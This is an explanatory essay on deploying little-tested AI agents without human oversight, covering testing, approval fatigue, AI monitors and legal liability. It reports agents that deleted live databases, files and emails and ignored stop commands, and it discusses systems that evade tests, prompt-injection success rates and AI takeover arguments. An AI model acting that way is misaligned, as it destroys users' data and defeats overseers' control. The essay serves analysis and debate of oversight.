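# Will people let little-tested AI systems act unmonitored, and how does legal liability affect the choice?

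## What counts as deploying a little-tested AI system to act unmonitored?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or machines, not only by producing text. Most current agents are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to software that lets them run code, edit files, send messages or make payments. A person describes what they want, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out. Businesses already use agents for programming, customer service and office paperwork, and mistakes in some of that work can destroy data, lose money or injure someone.

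Will people hand over work of that kind to an agent that has been tested little on it, when nobody is watching? And does the prospect of paying for the damage change what they do? The answers depend a good deal on what "tested", "watching" and "paying" mean, and an invented case helps define these terms.

### One firm, one database

Suppose a firm of ten people runs appointment software for dental clinics and uses a coding agent. An engineer asks the agent to clear duplicate records from a test copy of the database. The password she gives it also opens the live database. She switches on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking a person to approve each action, and goes to lunch. The agent hits an error, connects to the live database and deletes the table of appointments. The next morning, forty clinics open without a schedule, and one of them turns away a patient with an infected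 tooth who ends up in hospital. Apart from the patient, this is close to what happened to PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The company that trained the language model is a developer, and so is the software company that built the coding agent around it. The dental-software firm is the deployer, because it put the agent to work and gave it access to its systems. The engineer is the user. The patient is a third party because she has no contract with the developers, the deployer or the user. The clinics have a contract with the firm, which gives them rights that she lacks. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a freelancer who installs an agent on his own laptop is both deployer and user. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues use the terms differently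 in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper. They call whoever builds and operates the system around the model the "system deployer", which would include the maker of the coding agent.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys a plane ticket to Japan. Almost everyone involved could have prevented the loss. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld her credit card, and the airline could have required a human to make the purchase. Each can blame the others, and a court may hold someone liable who had no reasonable way to prevent it.

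### Testing, and why a benchmark score is not a test of the job

The risk the dental firm took depended on how well anyone had tested the agent on this task, how closely anyone watched it, and how bad and how permanent a mistake would be. These factors can vary independently. The firm could have tested the agent thoroughly on the job and still left it alone with the live database. It could have used the same untested agent but had the engineer approve every command. Or it could have given the agent a password that opened only the test copy, in which case neither the lack of testing nor the lunch break would have mattered much.

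An AI system is little-tested if nobody has measured its failure rate on the task well enough to bound the expected harm. Suppose the engineer had rehearsed the clean-up twenty times on realistic copies and seen no failure. An agent that fails 14% of the time would still get through twenty runs without a failure about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence she can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. If a failure costs $100,000, she can say only that the expected loss is below about $14,000 a run. For larger numbers of runs without a failure, n, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so three hundred runs lower the bound on the expected loss to about $1,000 a run, and thirty thousand lower it to about $10. Whether twenty runs are enough therefore depends on the stakes, and they are plenty when the worst outcome is a badly formatted spreadsheet.

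This arithmetic only works if the rehearsals resemble the real job. General benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, fall short here. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) discusses OSWorld, a benchmark with 369 tasks on common web and desktop applications. None of those tasks includes this firm's database or the password that gives the agent more access than it needs. Such benchmarks also score by completed tasks, so an attempt that stops harmlessly and one that wipes a disk can both be scored simply as failures. Small error rates also compound over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, finishes fifty steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

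Even a pass on a test that closely matches the real task can mislead. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that had agents compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. One agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and it would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

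Test results can also fail to carry over to a new setting. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the agent OpenClaw on a test email account without problems. She then connected it to her real inbox, and it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages while she told it to stop, according to Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

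It isn't fully settled what counts as a proper test. Shavit and colleagues suggest checking subtasks separately, starting with risky ones such as financial transactions, but they concede that these checks don't show whether the agent will chain the subtasks together reliably. They see few better options than running the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the work between developers, who build the test environments, and deployers, who set pass criteria for their own use. A ten-person firm may well neither build test environments nor set pass criteria. Over time, a track record, meaning a count of failures over a known amount of use under known conditions, can substitute for a test, at least until someone changes the model, the tools or the permissions.

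### What makes a task consequential

A task is consequential if a plausible mistake would destroy data, lose money or injure someone, and the deployer could not easily undo the result. In two recent cases, AI agents deleted a user's files through roughly the same kind of mistake, but only one of the users had a backup. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find a year of notes and his current syllabus gone, but recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a software developer who, by his own account on Reddit, had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614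 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to a location elsewhere, in this case to his live files. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history from which he could have rebuilt them, and he had no remote backup.

The stakes depend mostly on what an agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to act. The stakes differ between an agent that can only read a database and one that can write to it, however freely either plans its work. Feng and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator.

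### Levels of oversight

Engineers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who can only pull an emergency switch. They treat the level as a design choice, since the same agent with the same tools can be set to ask the user constantly or never. A person can prevent harm only by stepping in before it happens, so an AI system acts unmonitored when nobody is in a position to notice and stop a harmful action before it takes effect. This includes systems that log everything they do, if nobody can intervene in time.

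The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action before it happens, which stops any action that the person recognises as harmful. A prompt asking for permission to delete the live appointments table would probably have been enough in the dental case. Approval does little when a harmful request looks innocent, such as "clean up the test folder". Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and Perplexity, both of which sell agents, have each warned US standards officials about "approval fatigue", in which users get used to the prompts and stop reading them. When a user approves actions without reading the prompts, the work is effectively unmonitored. A lighter version asks for approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. This reduces the number of prompts, but someone, or the agent itself, then has to identify the critical steps correctly.

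An agent can keep working while a person watches, with the power to interrupt it. This suits errors that build up, such as an agent going round in circles or working from a misread file. It fails when the damage takes seconds or the watcher can't understand what is on the screen. Passi and Singh found that even specialists had trouble with the latter. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a numbering mismatch between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looked fine. Watching also fails if the stop command doesn't work, as happened to Yue. Casper and Mindermann ask developers to build shutdown controls outside the agent's own reasoning to prevent this kind of failure.

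Reviewing actions afterwards is too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent a repeat and lead to a repair if one is possible. For this reason, Shavit and colleagues want actions that people check only later to be the more reversible ones. Review can also involve a long record, which few users will read to check a one-line answer. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which exchanged 90 messages and 7,230 words to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east.

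Monitoring by another AI is hard to place in this order, because the monitor can be fast enough to block an action before it takes effect. Shavit and colleagues note that running the same model as a monitor can at least double the computing bill, that a cheaper model may miss what the main one does wrong, and that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can hijack both at once. Whether a person is still supervising depends on what the monitor does when it suspects a problem. If it holds the action until a person decides, a person is still supervising. If it blocks or permits actions on its own, no person is watching, and its miss rate needs testing just as the agent's failure rate does. If it only sends an alert, any response has to wait until someone reads it.

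Without oversight, safety depends on the agent's reliability and on the limits around it, such as passwords that give limited access, spending caps, sealed-off test environments and backups. Feng and colleagues think full autonomy may be justified where nothing the agent does can affect the outside world. But Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent blocked from taking an action could use an email account to persuade a person to take it instead.

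### Who pays

Five old legal ideas determine who could have to pay for the dental firm's accident, though how courts apply them to AI agents is partly unsettled.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient would argue that a careful firm does not give an agent the live password, turn off approvals and let it run unwatched. The firm would answer that everyone in the trade works this way. That answer has some weight, although a court can find a whole trade careless. Shavit and colleagues hope that agreed practices for agents could one day help define the "standard of care", the conduct the law expects of a prudent party.

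Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. If this rule applied to the firm, a thousand rehearsals would make the accident less likely but would not be a defence once it happened. US law applies strict liability to a fairly short list of situations, such as blasting with explosives.

Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. Here the claim is against the developers. The patient might argue that a coding agent has a defective design if it can delete a live database without a hard stop, or that its maker gave too little warning about auto-approval.

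Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong done by another who acts for it, as an employer is for an employee. If the engineer was careless at work, the firm is liable even if its managers did nothing wrong. It is harder to say whether the firm is liable in the same way for the agent's "mistakes", because the agent is not an employee or a legal person.

Indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. The maker of the coding agent might promise to cover claims against the firm, or its standard terms might require the firm to cover claims against the maker. Either way, the promise shifts losses from one company to the other. The patient isn't party to the contract, so she can still sue either company where the law allows. The promise is worth little if the company that made it can't pay.

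## Why do some expect people to hold back and others expect them to hand over control?

The dental firm had good reasons to be careful, because an outage could drive away customers and the patient could sue. Some writers think that reasons like these will keep most companies from letting unreliable agents do important work unmonitored. Others think that competition, convenience and misplaced trust in tests will usually outweigh them, as they did when the engineer went to lunch. Much of this debate is about AI systems far more capable than a coding agent, including ones that might seize power from people, but the arguments about why anyone would deploy a risky system also apply to ordinary agents.

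### The case for restraint

A technology that is hard to make safe won't necessarily cause many accidents, because people can decline to use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), before arguing that we shouldn't rely on it. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying. If house-cleaning robots tended to kill cats, few people would buy them. Accidents are also expensive for the company responsible. Carlsmith puts the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

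The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the case much further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They attribute the reliance on simple formulas largely to safety concerns, because testers can't foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work.

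Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already identified. The example shows how hard testing is, but it is weaker evidence that people hold back, because hospitals were already using the tool when it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor also credit regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, but no such agency has to approve a coding agent before a ten-person firm connects it to a database.

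Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think the gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably has held back agents for jobs such as booking travel. The gap closes slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers can't let a system learn by failing thousands of times. A 2026 paper they co-wrote proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

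The business argument works best when failures are frequent. Suppose an agent wipes a database once in every 5,000 jobs. A firm that gives it 500 jobs a year has about a 90% chance of avoiding an accident that year. The agent will look like excellent value to that firm, even if one accident would cost more than the work it has saved.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations give AI systems important decisions only after the systems have done well on less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything bigger. Summer Yue followed a short version of this process with OpenClaw, and her trial run still misled her.

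All of this assumes that cutting corners on safety hurts the company that does it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it often hasn't. They say US garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation all raced to the bottom on safety, because customers and workers couldn't judge the danger and companies could leave them to bear the cost of the harm. In their account, these races ended when regulation made companies bear that cost, and they count liability as one way to do this. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. They believe safety made the difference, but their sample is only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), and it was regulators, not customers, who took away Cruise's licence.

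They give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. It is hard to trace a particular harm to a recommendation algorithm, so companies suffered little immediate damage from the harms their algorithms caused, and competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on such algorithms more. They also concede that the threat of bankruptcy is little consolation if a company is big enough to do enormous damage first, for example because its agent controls almost every consumer device.

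They expect people to rely on audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, limited permissions and reversible actions rather than approve every action. They think that requiring human approval for everything destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the human starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. An engineer who switches on auto-approval is therefore consistent with their view, provided that her agent can't reach the live database.

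### Owners and their agents

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson considers a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes control and kills everyone. Among other unlikely things, the scenario requires the system's owners to notice nothing worrying, or to do nothing about it, until the system can hide its plans or fight them off. Hanson expects many near misses for each disaster like this, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He would make owners pay more for harm the closer it came to the full disaster, which would give them a reason to watch for early signs.

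In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Hanson draws on the economics of hiring someone to act for you. The person hiring, called the principal, can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can exploit this to earn extra, which economists call agency rent, and the principal gets less of what they wanted. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, until people lose any real influence over where society is going. Hanson replies that this would take far larger agency losses than any he knows of in the literature. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which in effect makes them infinitely smart, and the losses still come out modest. He suspects that even a twelve-year-old monarch is better off with clever ministers than with stupid ones. He also finds it plausible that losses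 grow in proportion to the value of the work, so that someone who delegates twice as much both gains and loses twice as much.

If Hanson is right, a more capable agent is usually worth having, and a company can manage one roughly as it manages its staff. That doesn't justify leaving agents unmonitored, though, because his list of what makes delegation harder includes actions that the principal can't see and agents that can easily coordinate with one another.

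Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Richard III was the "protector" of the boy king Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study delegation where strong institutions punish flagrant betrayal, so Hanson's conclusion holds for AI only if institutions can punish AI systems too. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless children lose their thrones more often than adult rulers do. The objection is fair, and Armstrong's examples don't show how often delegating to a more capable agent ends in disaster.

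Nearly all the economic models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas at the dental firm the engineer never considered that her agent might delete the live database. An economist could write a model in which the principal overlooks a ruinous option, but the ruin would follow directly from that assumption, and the model wouldn't show how often real people overlook such options. Models in which the agent is smarter than the principal are rare too, because economists have had more reason to study sophisticated companies dealing with less sophisticated individuals. Hanson is right that this literature doesn't predict disaster, but economists have hardly examined the conditions that might produce one.

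Those who expect people to hold back can answer that users who can't keep an AI system to its task will notice and stop using it. The other side doubts that users will notice in time, or that they will stop.

### The case for handover

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that they look only at the most conservative organisations and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Two days before the group began writing, an update it describes as untested led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. Grok's owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

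The AI Futures Project also points out that general-purpose chatbots let people adopt AI without anyone in charge agreeing to it. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its doctors, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by opening a browser. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also mentions a study in which AI tools made programmers less productive. If that is true, the tools spread quickly anyway, which counts against the idea that businesses only adopt AI that is profitable.

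These figures are good evidence that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but poor evidence that they give up control. The doctor on the AI Futures team describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the chatbot whether he has missed anything, but he still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that although 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure, because a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. It thinks this may have happened in April 2025, though the US government denies it.

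Carlsmith relies on incentives more than adoption figures. He considers AI agents that make plans, understand their own situation and might seek power over people. Whether a company deploys one depends on how likely it thinks the agent is to misbehave and on what the company stands to gain or lose. A company can therefore deploy a dangerous agent because it misjudges the agent or because others would bear most of the harm.

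Ignoring other people's losses can be rational. Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit and everyone shares the damage. The dental firm's outage put a patient in hospital. The firm would lose some customers over an outage, but it has no financial reason to consider the harm to the patient unless she can sue successfully. Carlsmith notes that, unlike climate change, a big enough AI disaster would quickly hurt the people who caused it. But any single deployment may add so little to that risk that fear of a disaster doesn't stop them.

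Competition discourages caution because a company that spends six extra months on testing may lose its market to one that doesn't. It can respond by testing less, which puts pressure on its rival to test even less. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first, and he suggests that markets, regulation and liability may have kept them from repeatedly lowering safety standards to compete. He is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor here than their conclusions suggest, since all three think the pressure is real and that law can offset it. They disagree about how far it will.

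Carlsmith adds that the more companies can deploy a dangerous system, the more likely it is that one of them will. Suppose a hundred companies have access to the same system, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one deploys it is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In reality their judgements are not independent, because they see many of the same test results. That makes it less likely that any company gets it wrong, but if one does, many others probably will too.

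How much the most reckless companies matter depends on the kind of harm. If a system can copy itself across the internet, one reckless company is enough to cause widespread harm. If the worst it can do is delete its owner's files, careful companies lose nothing, and the total damage depends on how the typical company behaves. With ordinary agents, the most aggressive adopters matter mainly if their competitors feel forced to follow.

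Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful and do well in every test. He doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that obviously misbehaves. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, smarter than humans, that will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, people would find it very hard to refuse the chimps' help, even if they suspected the chimps might one day turn on them. Anyone who refused would fall behind rivals who accepted.

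Test results mean less if a system behaves differently when tested. Carlsmith gives an example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms multiplied, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed. Deleting whatever failed the test was enough to produce this behaviour, even though the organisms had no intentions.

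Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can also examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. Limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions, would also contain some of the damage. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against much smarter AI.

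The two camps give similar advice about present-day agents. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by members of both camps, recommends that AI should not control critical systems autonomously. The camps disagree about whether people will follow that advice.

### What each side predicts

The AI Futures Project expects the important early adopters to be AI companies, which face little regulation and know the technology best, along with politicians, their staff and the military. It cites $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so evidence from the military can't count against their argument. Their argument implies that, in civilian work, careful companies will do better than reckless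 ones. Their case would be weaker if companies whose agents caused serious harm kept their customers and continued to grow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that agents will take on consequential work only after building a track record on less consequential work, and that they will reach hospitals and aviation late. In April 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and called the adoption rate a key number to watch. If Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project are right, agents will instead get into important work before anyone has measured how often they fail, especially where outsiders bear the harm or nobody can trace it. PocketOS's agent could delete both the live database and the backups, which fits this second prediction, but one case can't show how common such access is.

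According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenClaw's performance on Yue's inbox would not count as working, but one failure is weak evidence of how such assistants perform overall.

The two sides disagree most clearly about what happens after an accident. Those who expect restraint predict that people will use the technology less, or at least under tighter limits. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear power, which faced a backlash in many countries because people felt the effects of poor safety locally. They also mention the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Automated trading continued, but with new curbs such as circuit breakers,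 which halt trading automatically.

Carlsmith expects early accidents to help less than people hope. Developers may fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, training that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people catch. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will notice and correct. And some companies will carry on despite knowing the risk, because they think it is small or the profits are large. He points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He concedes that harm from AI may be quicker and easier to trace, which should make it a better deterrent.

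Grok's quick return fits Carlsmith's prediction, but it is weak evidence because the episode destroyed no data and most users lost nothing. Accidents that cost the deployer real money would be a better test. Some months later, one could check how many jobs the company gives its agents, what share of actions it auto-approves and which systems the agents can reach. Giving the agents as much work as before would not show recklessness if the company had fixed the fault and taken away the live password. One could also check whether its competitors had changed their settings, since most of them will have had no serious accident of their own to learn from.

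## How much oversight do users and companies give up today?

Companies rarely publish how many of their agents' actions happen without human approval. Agent developers can count these actions across all their customers, and Anthropic has released several such counts for Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes one of these counts and also covers agents that other businesses have built on Anthropic's models.

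### What users of a coding agent do

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, so these users had chosen to turn off the approval requests.

Part of the rise in auto-approval may occur because people who keep using the tool differ from those who quit. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start, and the figure for new users includes people who tried the agent and gave up.

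Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

I would be cautious about that reading.

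Only about a third of interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already has enough help to continue alone. Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In those sessions, an instruction from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. If new and experienced users of the tool differ in the same way, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, interrupt about once per hundred actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, about 0.75 times. The comparison is rough because knowing a task isn't the same as knowing the tool, but interruptions per turn can clearly rise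 while interruptions per action fall.

The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. The increase was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs.

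The later study found that, on average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. At the dental firm, the engineer decided to clear the duplicates, and the agent decided to connect to the live database. Work also moved closer to live systems, with deploying, configuring and running software growing from 14% to 21% of sessions over the seven months. These figures leave out non-interactive use, in which no user exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes much of the least supervised work.

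### Earned trust or fading attention?

Anthropic's counts don't distinguish between an engineer who switches on auto-approval after 750 sessions with safeguards in place and one who does so at the same point because they are tired of clicking "yes". The first engineer might have watched the agent do the same kind of job hundreds of times, given it a password that opens only test data, and kept checking its progress every few minutes.

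Some figures from inside Anthropic fit the careful engineer better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete more tasks without becoming less likely to ruin one.

How people respond when the risk changes would be better evidence of whether they have good reason to trust a system or have stopped paying attention. People who trust a system because of its track record should auto-approve more in a sealed test environment than on a live system. When a new model replaces the one they know, they should go back to checking for a while, because the old track record no longer applies. People who have stopped paying attention would do neither, and would approve prompts increasingly fast, whatever the prompts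 contained. The most direct test is to insert a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic later paid for a test of this kind.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Earlier that year, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an Anthropic figure of 93% and argued that many of these approvals involved no real review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users have written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

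A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% were for harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. To judge users' attention, one needs to know how many dangerous prompts they refuse.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

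Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but most of the failure was present before testers had much time to tire. Even early in a session, about 83% of them let the dangerous command through.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than an engineer at work. Unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, testers who saw it late may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify a product change.

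In auto mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), when Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and system command. In August, auto mode became the default for individual and team plans. The AI monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

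Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Still, the evidence is fairly good that this monitor catches more than a typical person clicking through prompts. The evidence that it is good enough for a live database is much weaker, since it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

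Without an AI monitor, some companies would probably have had no monitor at all. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely. The new default will make later usage figures harder to interpret, because Claude now acts without asking even for people who never open the settings. Before August, it did so only for users who had chosen to allow it.

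Evidence from other developers is thinner. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar settings, including an automatic reviewer and full access. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Codex and its own agent against instructions hidden in outside content, such as web pages. Against an OpenAI model, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with the automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with full access. Against three Claude models, 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode, so the auto mode monitor had very little to stop. These results don't show how many people use each setting.

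### Complacency, and a human who can't really intervene

Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people stop checking a system closely because it usually works. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from too many prompts. Passi and Singh argue that complacency can make a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one. If one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous and an engineer sees fifty a day, she will see a dangerous one about every hundred working days, and in between she will learn that reading the prompts is a waste of time.

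Asking for approval less often should relieve fatigue, but it won't cure complacency if almost all the remaining prompts are harmless. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two, because testers who had seen more prompts had also gone longer without seeing a dangerous one. A study could separate them by independently varying the number of prompts and the share that are dangerous.

A supervisor needs more than attention. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, think this kind of control is often nominal. They say a person can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, can see what it is doing, can limit what it does and can step in before the damage is done. Approval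 prompts are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done, and Passi and Singh found that the makers of agents concentrate on these prompts and on pause buttons, and neglect the knowledge and visibility that would make them useful.

Passi and Singh warn that such users can become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for a failure that others helped cause. To avoid this, they want deployers to name who can halt an agent or revoke its passwords, and to give that person the time, training and authority to do it.

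Their argument rests largely on fieldwork in a laboratory, and it doesn't establish how often oversight fails elsewhere. Better information also wouldn't have helped most of Anthropic's testers, who were shown a clearly dangerous command and approved it anyway.

### One company that set out to double its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it joins the product. This is a form of oversight, because the reviewer can stop a bad change before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

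By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. If the 89% comes from the same early months as the baseline for volume, the company was producing about nine times as many pull requests without human review as before (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9).

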